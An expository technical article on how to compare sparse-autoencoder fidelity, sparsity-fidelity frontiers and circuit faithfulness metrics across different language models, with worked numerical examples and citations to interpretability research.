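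Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average over all tokens, is a stricter baseline than zero ablation. Suppose a model's loss is 3 nats normally, 8 under mean ablation and 13 under zero ablation. A useless SAE that outputs the mean for every token scores 0.5 against the zero baseline and 0 against the mean baseline. An SAE with a delta loss of 0.1 scores 0.99 against zero and 0.98 against the mean. Mean ablation still gives an SAE credit for restoring massive activations, because these occur at only a few positions and averaging over all tokens largely removes them.

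Mean ablation also doesn't make different hook points comparable. Lieberum and colleagues note that it raises the loss far more in the residual stream than in a single attention or MLP layer. Suppose mean ablation of one MLP's output raises the loss by 0.2, and an SAE there has a delta loss of 0.02. That SAE scores 0.90, well below the residual-stream SAE's 0.98, although it raises the loss only a fifth as much.

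With a baseline this weak, good and mediocre SAEs both score near the top of the scale. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE had a loss recovered of 0.995 with a training budget of 5 million and 0.997 with 500 million. Its autointerp score rose from 0.648 to 0.689 over the same range. These SAEs had an L0 of roughly 1,700 to 1,900, which also makes a high loss recovered easier to reach.

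### GPT-4 at 98.2 per cent

The best-known illustration dates from 2024, when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. The training data was 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens. The SAE's fidelity, measured against zero ablation, was 98.2 per cent.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" puts the share of loss recovered in a footnote. It argues that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well. It instead reports that GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in has the same loss as a language model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

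Both figures describe the same spliced model. If deletion raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, for example, the missing 1.8 per cent would be a delta loss of 0.18 nats. That is a small share of the distance to random guessing, but language models improve slowly with compute, and late in training a gain of that size can take most of the total compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have learned much of what GPT-4 learned, so the 10 per cent figure doesn't mean that the SAE explains a tenth of GPT-4.

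### Loss in units of training compute

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire use a version of this measure that they call pretraining compute recovered. Their method splits a model's weight matrices, rather than its activations, into simple pieces, and a second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. They applied it to a 67-million-parameter model with a loss of 2.71 nats, then found the point in the model's training run where the loss equaled that of the decomposed version. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what each version would score if the baseline were a uniform guess over the model's 50,277-token vocabulary.

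| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered | Score against a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% | 0.999 |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 0.984 |
| Those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% | 0.972 |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 0.962 |

Compute recovered falls by a factor of ten while the other score barely moves.

The appeal of the measure is greatest when the models differ in size. Delisle and Tan's SAEs raised the loss by 0.08 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B. But GPT-2's loss was 3.96 to begin with and Gemma's was 2.88, and the last 0.08 nats probably took Gemma's developer far more training. A standard model of how loss falls with compute $C$ makes this precise. Suppose $L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is a floor that no amount of training can get below, and let $R = L(C) - E$ be the model's distance from that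 floor. The fraction of compute that a spliced model retains is then

$$c = \left(1+\frac{\Delta L}{R}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a delta loss of 0.1 leaves a model 2 nats above its floor with 38 per cent of its compute, and a more advanced model, 1 nat above its floor, with 15 per cent.

The formula is also sensitive to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the 15 per cent would become 39 per cent. The score therefore depends as much on the developer's scaling curve as on its SAE, and large developers rarely have reason to publish that curve. Outsiders could rebuild it if the developer released checkpoints from training. Otherwise they have to trust the developer's number, which is a weakness in a metric meant for comparison.

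The percentage also depends on which curve of loss against compute is used. Gao and colleagues use the compute needed to train a model to comparable loss, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues use earlier points in a single training run. A run stopped at 10 per cent of its compute is usually worse than a model planned for that budget, so the single-run method will tend to give higher percentages. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that comparing models assumes both used their compute about equally well. If a developer kept training a small model long after the gains had levelled off, the end of its curve is flat, so a slight rise in loss translates into a large loss of compute.

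They nevertheless think their 8 to 27 per cent compares favourably with GPT-4's 10 per cent, because they replaced the whole model and Gao and colleagues replaced one layer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the models differ so much in scale.

These difficulties all arise outside interpretability too. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) uses the same kind of conversion to estimate how much less pretraining a model needs when it can look up documents. It fits a curve to losses across many model sizes and data budgets, projects each new loss onto the curve, and gives confidence intervals for some of its estimates. Researchers could do the same for SAEs on open model families, which would at least show how much the result depends on the fit.

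### Nats per token and nats per byte

Delta loss is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose A's tokens average 4 bytes of text and B's average 3, and both developers report a delta loss of 0.1. A document of 12,000 bytes is 3,000 tokens for A and 4,000 for B, so the SAEs add 300 nats to A's total loss and 400 to B's. Per byte, the delta loss is 0.025 for A and 0.033 for B:

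$$\Delta L_{\text{byte}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{token}}}{\text{average bytes per token}}.$$

The average has to be calculated from the test text, because a tokeniser that is efficient on English prose may be inefficient on code or Thai. Delisle and Tan scored 256 passages per model, which gave 17,558 predictions for GPT-2 and 18,097 for each Gemma model. The counts are this close partly because Delisle and Tan cut every passage off at 128 tokens. The cutoff creates a different mismatch, because a model with longer tokens is scored on more of the text in a truncated passage.

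Loss recovered doesn't need to be corrected for bytes per token, which cancels out of the ratio, but vocabulary size still affects the score if it sets the deletion baseline. Compute-equivalent loss avoids both problems by comparing a model only with earlier or smaller versions that use the same tokeniser.

*DLM-Scope* measures the change in a diffusion language model's loss on masked tokens. This is a different prediction task from an ordinary language model's, so no conversion can make the two models' results comparable.

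### How much of the model to replace

The SAE figures above come from splicing in an SAE at one layer at a time, with the rest of the network intact. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* averages such results over all layers, which doesn't measure the effect of splicing in every SAE at once. If 30 SAEs each raise the loss by 0.1 nats and the increases add up, the total is 3 nats. The actual increase could be larger, because each SAE learned from clean activations and would now receive altered ones, or smaller, if later SAEs lose mostly what earlier ones have already lost. Measuring the combined effect requires a run with all the SAEs in place, and researchers who build replacement models for circuit analysis have to deal with this effect.

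The choice of token positions also matters. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on a model that handles both images and text, and found loss recovered fairly competitive with that of SAEs on text-only models. But when the SAE was spliced in at every token position, accuracy on questions about images fell almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The paper says this is probably because the SAEs learned mainly from image captions, while the test used multiple-choice questions. The loss was measured on held-out data from the captioning set, so it did not reflect this failure.

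### Harder tests than average loss

Bushnaq and colleagues go further and test the worst case. If some pieces of a model are unimportant for a given token, it shouldn't matter how much of each one remains. They therefore use an optimiser to find the amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces that change the predictions most. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. They accept the second result as a clear failure, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. Two developers could compare such figures only if they gave the optimiser the same number of steps and the same freedom to vary the pieces.

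To test explanations as well as reconstruction, Gao and colleagues used simple text patterns to describe when each latent in GPT-2 small is active, predicted the latents' values from those descriptions, and spliced the resulting decoder output into the model. An SAE would fail this test if it reconstructed well but its latents were unintelligible, or if its latents were clear but missed most of what the model does. The patterns captured more of GPT-2 than a model of adjacent word pairs would, though they are far too crude to describe most of what a language model computes. SAEs with fewer active latents did better on this test, whereas ordinary delta loss generally improves as more latents are active.

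## Sparsity, width and the sparsity–fidelity frontier

Delta loss and FVU both tend to improve as an SAE uses more latents per token (a higher L0), so a fidelity score means little without its L0. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained three SAE designs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, all with about 32,000 latents and the same training budget. The TopK SAE explained 68.1 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token, explained 68.0 per cent, and JumpReLU explained 76.3 per cent. But JumpReLU had settled at an L0 of about 100, compared with 32 for the other two, and Koriagin and colleagues therefore decline to rank the designs.

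### Drawing and comparing frontiers

Researchers usually compare whole curves of fidelity against sparsity. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues fixed the width, trained several SAEs with different sparsity penalties, and plotted each one's delta loss against its L0. The best SAEs lie towards the bottom left, where both are low. The sparsity–fidelity frontier is the curve through the best fidelity reached at each L0.

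One frontier dominates another if its fidelity is at least as good at every L0 in the range and better somewhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claim this for Gated SAEs, which decide separately which latents are active and how strongly. At every site they tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated frontier beat the standard one. Gated SAEs take up to 1.5 times as much compute to train, so the researchers gave the standard SAEs 50 per cent more latents to compensate. On some curves, an SAE with more active latents had worse fidelity than a sparser one, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training. A single SAE may therefore not represent the best that a method can do.

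Often neither of two methods is better at every sparsity level. *Aligned Training* plots the score for removing misleading associations from a classifier against L0. Its method scored higher at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B standard training was marginally better up to an L0 of about 110, after which the new method was better by a growing margin. When the curves cross like this, an accurate report states where they cross and which method is better on each side.

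A single summary number hides the crossing, and the choice of summary can decide the winner. Take these invented delta losses for two developers' SAEs:

| L0 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 160 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

B is better at an L0 of 20 and 40, and A is better from 80 upwards. If a reviewer compares the curves by average height, the result depends on the range of L0 and the scale of its axis. On a logarithmic axis, B has the better average between 20 and 80 (0.198 against 0.210 for A), and A has the better average between 20 and 320 (0.156 against 0.160 for B). Between 20 and 160, B is better on a logarithmic axis (0.177 against 0.180), but A is better on a linear one (0.153 against 0.158), which gives more weight to high L0.

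Interpolation can also change the result. Many SAE designs can't hit an exact L0, so researchers estimate fidelity at a common L0 from neighbouring points. If A's developer had measured only at L0s of 20 and 160, a straight line would give a delta loss of 0.21 at an L0 of 80, and B would win with 0.15. A straight line on logarithmic axes, the method Gao and colleagues used, gives 0.144, and A would win. A's measured value is 0.14, so the logarithmic line is much closer here, but training more SAEs is better than interpolating.

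Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone with a new SAE method to train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many of their metrics correlate strongly with sparsity, so researchers who test at a single L0 can mistake the effect of a change in sparsity for a better method. They consider a good sparsity–fidelity frontier necessary but not sufficient because, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 would sit in the best possible corner of the plot without explaining anything.

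### Width and training

A frontier holds width fixed because wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0. Gao and colleagues say outright that comparing errors across widths is unfair, since a wider dictionary can pass more information through the same number of active latents. The results of Koriagin and colleagues for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B show the size of the effect. Every SAE in this table is a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 32, and the figures are the best explained variance at each setting:

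| Training tokens | 16k latents | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| 640 million | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

With enough training, making an SAE eight times wider adds almost seven points. But the widest SAE trained on 128 million tokens does worse than one a quarter of its width trained on 640 million. After 640 million tokens, the narrowest SAE had almost stopped improving, while the widest was still getting better. Comparing SAEs at equal training tokens therefore partly measures how close each one is to being fully trained. Gemma Scope handles this by training wider SAEs for longer, using 4 billion tokens for 16,000 latents and 16 billion for a million. Its curves for different widths therefore also reflect different amounts of training.

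An SAE's advertised width can also overstate how many latents it uses, because some are dead, meaning they have stopped activating altogether. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own experiments, up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7 per cent were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

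Extra live latents also don't necessarily represent new concepts. Lieberum and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow SAE seems to become several specialised latents in a wider one. They think it's plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to learn common combinations of existing features rather than new features. For example, a single latent for "formal French" adds less to L0 than separate latents for "formal" and "French", even though it represents no new concept.

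### Equal L0 in models of different sizes

If A and B are different models, matching width and L0 doesn't make the task equally hard. The best-known evidence is a scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active per token, the normalised error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

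The left-hand term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. At a fixed $k$ it is proportional to $n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}$, so the exponent is about −0.16 when $k$ is 32 and −0.22 when $k$ is 128. Each doubling of width therefore reduces this term by 11 per cent when $k$ is 32 and by 14 per cent when $k$ is 128. The right-hand term doesn't depend on width, so adding latents doesn't reduce that part of the error.

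For 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 32, the formula gives an error of 0.51. Raising $k$ to 128 reduces the error to 0.43. Keeping $k$ at 32 and making the SAE 1,024 times wider reduces it to 0.30, of which 0.20 doesn't depend on width in the formula. This 0.20 applies only to the range of widths that the fit covers, because an infinitely wide SAE would reconstruct everything. The formula also holds only for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

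Gao and colleagues then held $k$ at 32 and varied the subject model within the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and widening the SAE reduced their error more slowly because the scaling exponent was smaller. If the exponent were 0.16 for a small model and 0.12 for a large one (invented figures), halving the part of the error that depends on width would take 76 times as many latents for the small model and about 320 times for the large one. A comparison at equal width and L0 therefore favours the developer with the smaller model.

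Koriagin and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they trained TopK SAEs with 32,000 latents on middle layers of three Qwen3 models. The best explained variance was 79.6 per cent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 74.3 per cent for the one with 8 billion. These results come from single training runs without error bars, and explained variance also depends on how each model's activations vary. The gap of 5.3 points is not much larger than the differences between layers of one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs of the same width explained 71.3 per cent of the variance at layer 5, 68.1 at layer 15 and 69.7 at layer 25.

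*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied this variation between layers by fitting a version of Gao and colleagues' law separately to each of the 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. The benefit of extra width was high near the input, dropped to a low in the middle layers, and peaked about five-sixths of the way through. At that peak, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the value Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. A developer who reports a layer halfway through the model could therefore see less benefit from a wider SAE than one who reports a later layer.

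Zaher and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the activations. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature, how sharply the surface they lie on bends. An SAE approximates that surface with flat pieces, so the approximation should be worse where the surface has many dimensions or bends sharply. Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent in both models, but it rises with the other geometric measures. To separate their effects, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. Except on the lowest-dimensional surfaces, intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The evidence from the real models is weaker, because Gemma Scope's wider SAEs also had more training and most layers have SAEs of only two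 widths.

An L0 of 64 is also a different constraint for activations of different sizes. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so 64 active latents amount to 8.3 per cent of the dimensions in GPT-2 small and 1.8 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Matching this percentage instead of L0 would be fair only if the number of concepts a model represents at each token grew in proportion to its dimensions, which none of these scaling studies tests.

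### Whether each model has a right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0, roughly the number of features present at a typical token, and that an SAE forced below it learns the wrong features. Comparing SAEs on a frontier plot, by contrast, assumes that any L0 is acceptable and that only the fidelity achieved at that L0 matters.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model represents "legal citation" and "formal prose" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1, and 80 per cent of citations occur in formal prose. The SAE can use only one latent per citation. If that latent represents "legal citation" alone, the reconstruction leaves out formal prose for 80 per cent of citations, and the average squared error is 0.80. If the latent also includes 0.8 of the "formal prose" direction, the error is 0.04 when the prose is formal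 and 0.64 when it isn't, an average of 0.16. Training will therefore favour the mixed latent, although it wrongly signals formal prose for a fifth of citations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect in artificial data with known features. In their smallest test, five features were each present 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. Four of its latents gained a component of the fifth feature, which tended to occur alongside the other four. When they reversed the correlation, that component became negative.

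In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. With L0 limited to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. A frontier plot would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also mixed features but left many latents correct.

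Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect evidence that SAE latents mix features. Mixed latents share components, so their directions should be more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average similarity between pairs of latents in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents were best at detecting known concepts at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

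They acknowledge that some of the measure's curves have a broad, shallow minimum, so it is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. A single L0 may not be best for every latent in an SAE. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. The best L0 may also depend on the purpose. Gao and colleagues found that as L0 rose, latents became harder to explain with simple text patterns, while their ability to detect known concepts first improved and then got worse.

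Suppose nevertheless that A's activations usually combine 60 features and B's combine 200. If both developers use an L0 of 60, A's SAE can be correct, but B's has to mix features. The mixing lowers B's reconstruction error, so the score may not reveal the damage. If each developer uses the best L0 for its own model, both dictionaries can be correct, but B's SAE can use more than three times as many latents to reconstruct each activation. Neither comparison is entirely fair. The published evidence doesn't show that real models differ this much, since the two that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared had about the same best L0, and both are small. Until someone tests more models, developers could report results at both the common L0 and their own preferred L0, with the rule they used to choose the latter. They should also sweep L0 well beyond 200, because a sweep that stops there can't show whether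 the best value is higher.

### Description length as a common currency

Another approach is to charge for L0 and width in the same unit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who has its decoder. For each token, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With $n$ latents and $B$ bits for each value, the cost in bits is at most about

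$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n).$$

Identifying one latent in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, so identifying 50 active latents takes $50 \times 14 = 700$ bits. In a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents, each takes 20 bits to identify, so 50 active latents take 1,000 bits and 700 bits are enough for only 35. If we count only these bits, the fair comparison for a narrow SAE at an L0 of 50 is the wide SAE at an L0 of 35.

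Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the full formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation's 768 numbers directly. They also calculate 13,993 bits for the extreme case of one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula as written gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, though it is the only one that loses information.

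They choose an SAE by setting a maximum error, training SAEs of many widths and sparsities that meet it, and picking the one with the shortest description. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, very sparse, wide SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, and dense, narrow ones learned small fragments. The SAEs with the shortest description were in between, and their latents looked like pen strokes that many digits share.

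Description length can also penalise the feature splitting that L0 rewards. Suppose two independent concepts are each present at 10 per cent of tokens. An SAE with one latent for each concept has an L0 of 0.20. If a third latent fires when both concepts are present, and the original two fire only when their concept appears alone, L0 falls to 0.19 and the SAE looks sparser. But with the most efficient code for whether each latent is on, the two-latent SAE needs 0.938 bits per token and the three-latent one needs 0.954. If the concepts occurred together often enough, the extra latent would reduce the number of bits needed.

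Counting only the bits that name the active latents leaves out several other parts of the total, including the bits that store their values. At 7 bits per value, 50 latents in the narrow dictionary take 1,050 bits, which is enough for 38 latents in the wide one, compared with 35 when only names are counted. Two SAEs may also need different precision to stay within the same error, so each developer has to measure it.

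The dictionary also takes bits to send. For activations with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, sending the decoder at 8 bits per number takes about 300 million bits for the narrow SAE and 19 billion for the wide one. Over a billion tokens, that is 0.3 and 19 bits per token, which hardly matters. Over a million tokens, it is about 300 and 19,000 bits per token, and the wide SAE's dictionary takes far more bits than its active latents. Human readers also have to learn what the latents mean, and a million labels take much longer to learn than 16,000.

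A short description can also be meaningless, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a separate condition that a reader should be able to understand each latent independently of the others. But the number of bits would be the same even if every latent were unintelligible, so description length can't replace autointerp scores or tests on known concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a fixed width, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. Developers comparing SAEs on different models would first have to agree on what counts as equal error, which again raises the difficulties with normalising FVU and delta loss. They would also have to convert bits per token to bits per byte if their tokenisers differ. Even so, description length is better than L0 alone for comparing SAEs of different widths on one model, and reporting it takes little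 extra work.

### The minimum contents of a frontier report

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping reconstruction, sparsity, downstream loss and the meaning of latents as separate results, and recording how the developer centred and scaled the activations. For another team to compare its own frontier with a published one, the report also needs at least the following:

- Every width tested, with a separate curve for each.
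- The L0 grid, measured on the same tokens as the fidelity score, with each SAE plotted as its own point and the interpolation method stated. A target L0 set in training isn't enough, because designs such as JumpReLU can use more latents on some texts than on others.
- The number of training tokens at each width, and how many of them were unique. Koriagin and colleagues matched the quality of fresh data with 8 to 64 times fewer unique activations by reusing them. But when they cut a run of 128 million tokens to 1 million unique activations, explained variance in the narrowest SAE fell from 0.639 to 0.580.
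- The share of dead latents and the rule for counting them. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, and a shorter window would count more latents as dead.
- The number of training seeds at each point, with the results for each seed.
- The layer and hook point, along with the total number of layers, so that readers can work out the relative depth.

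## Circuit metrics across models

Circuit metrics test claims about which parts of a model carry out a particular task. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without showing this. Faithfulness depends on a baseline, much as loss recovered does. A circuit that includes the whole model is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so a circuit's size matters for the same reason that L0 does.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

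Researchers often test circuits on tasks with one correct and one incorrect answer. Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives every token a raw score called a logit. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect one's. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, $F(C)$ the average with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $F(\varnothing)$ the average with everything ablated. Then

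$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4. Two invented circuits, with logit differences of 3.0 and 4.4, would get these scores:

| Ablated score $F(\varnothing)$ | Circuit at 3.0 | Circuit at 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.875 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

An ablated score of −4 is plausible if the reference values come from a prompt with the opposite answer, and a score of 2 is plausible if they still favour the correct answer. In a real model, changing the reference values would also change $F(C)$.

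The circuit at 4.4 exceeds 100 per cent because ablation has removed components that suppressed the correct answer. Exceeding 100 per cent doesn't make a circuit better, since one at 120 per cent is as far from the full model's behaviour as one at 80 per cent. A table that ranks circuits from highest to lowest is therefore misleading.

A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out components that the model uses. Suppose two attention heads both supply the correct answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but ablating that head breaks the circuit and not the full model. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same components are removed. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post, gives the formal condition that $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the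 circuit. A circuit of 20 components has over a million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for missing components by intervening in both directions. Putting corrupted values into a normal run one head at a time would miss both heads in the example, because each compensates for the other. Putting normal values into a corrupted run would find both but miss components that work only together.

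Minimality requires every component in the circuit to make a difference. A circuit can pass this test even if a smaller one would do the same job, and it is much harder to show that no smaller one would. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested claims about circuit size on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Showing that some small set of attention heads was enough took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, while ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000.

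### The indirect-object circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much faithfulness depends on the ablation method. Their main case was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, calculated as $F(C)/F(M)$ without subtracting an ablated score.

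In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over a reference set of similar sentences that name three different people. They did this separately for each token position, because some heads belong to the circuit only at certain positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
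| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of the mean (resample ablation) | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use a larger reference set for the mean | Higher |

Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its edges, so edge ablation at the specified positions was the closest test of their claim. It gave a median score well over 100 per cent. The drop from resampling was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.

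The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89 per cent. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 per cent, because the circuit scores 200 per cent on the prompt where the full model's logit difference is only 0.5. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

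They found similar problems in other circuits. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three options. Replacing all its activations with means reduced its accuracy to chance, about 33 per cent. Resampling reduced it to 0 per cent, because the new values always came from an athlete in a different sport. The ablated score in the faithfulness formula can therefore differ greatly between ablation methods, even for the same model and task.

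The choice of ablation method also determines which task is being tested. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. After two were adapted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling version. In the GPT-2 example, zero ablation tests whether the circuit includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only the choice of name. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

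### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed ablation method, different searches of one model can return different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches on random resamples of the same prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. The average over three tasks was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8.

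The search method matters at least as much. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the search on a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a range of years. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, but these circuits ranged in size from 10 to 28, and two of them had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit. A developer could report a circuit just over a third the size of a rival's only by configuring the search differently.

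Better methods should remove some of this variation. Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. For the fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method whose circuits are as stable as those from a standard method, or more stable, at comparable faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so there may be no single circuit to find when a search mixes templates.

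Some variation would remain even with perfect measurement. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks small enough to check every candidate circuit and finds several that reproduce the same behaviour without error. The differences may be superficial, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that search methods returned structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If that holds generally, developers of weaker models will tend to have more circuits to choose from.

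Choosing among candidates also inflates the result. A simulation by He and colleagues tested the usual practice, which is to run every candidate on the same prompts and accept a claim if any candidate passes. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice still accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

### Counting parts in different models

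He and colleagues also show that circuit size can differ between models that perform equally well. They run a model on one sentence but replace the outputs of a few attention heads with those from a sentence that has a different answer. The replacement succeeds if the model then prefers the other sentence's answer. They define circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which replacement succeeds on more than a chosen share of prompts.

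On the indirect-object task with a threshold of 90 per cent, GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. All six models were 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five needed two heads and others three. One model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. If developer A reports a two-head circuit and developer B a three-head one, a new seed or a slightly longer training run can produce the same difference.

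Circuit sizes are also hard to compare across architectures. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with four times as many heads and MLPs has about sixteen times as many possible edges. Some models also split each MLP into many experts and send each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and 8 process a given token, a circuit that includes 4 of those 8 contains half of the active experts but only about 6 per cent of all the experts in the layer. Developers would have to agree on which percentage to report and whether to count the router that chooses the experts.

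The choice of unit also affects what a circuit can show. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples but contain largely the same MLPs whatever the task. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. Circuits made of SAE latents also depend on the SAE, because feature splitting can enlarge the circuit without any change in the model.

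### Keeping a fixed share of the model

One way to compare models of different sizes is to report the share of the model that a circuit keeps. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the faithfulness of circuits that keep 5 per cent of edges. The models it covers include GPT-2 and instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

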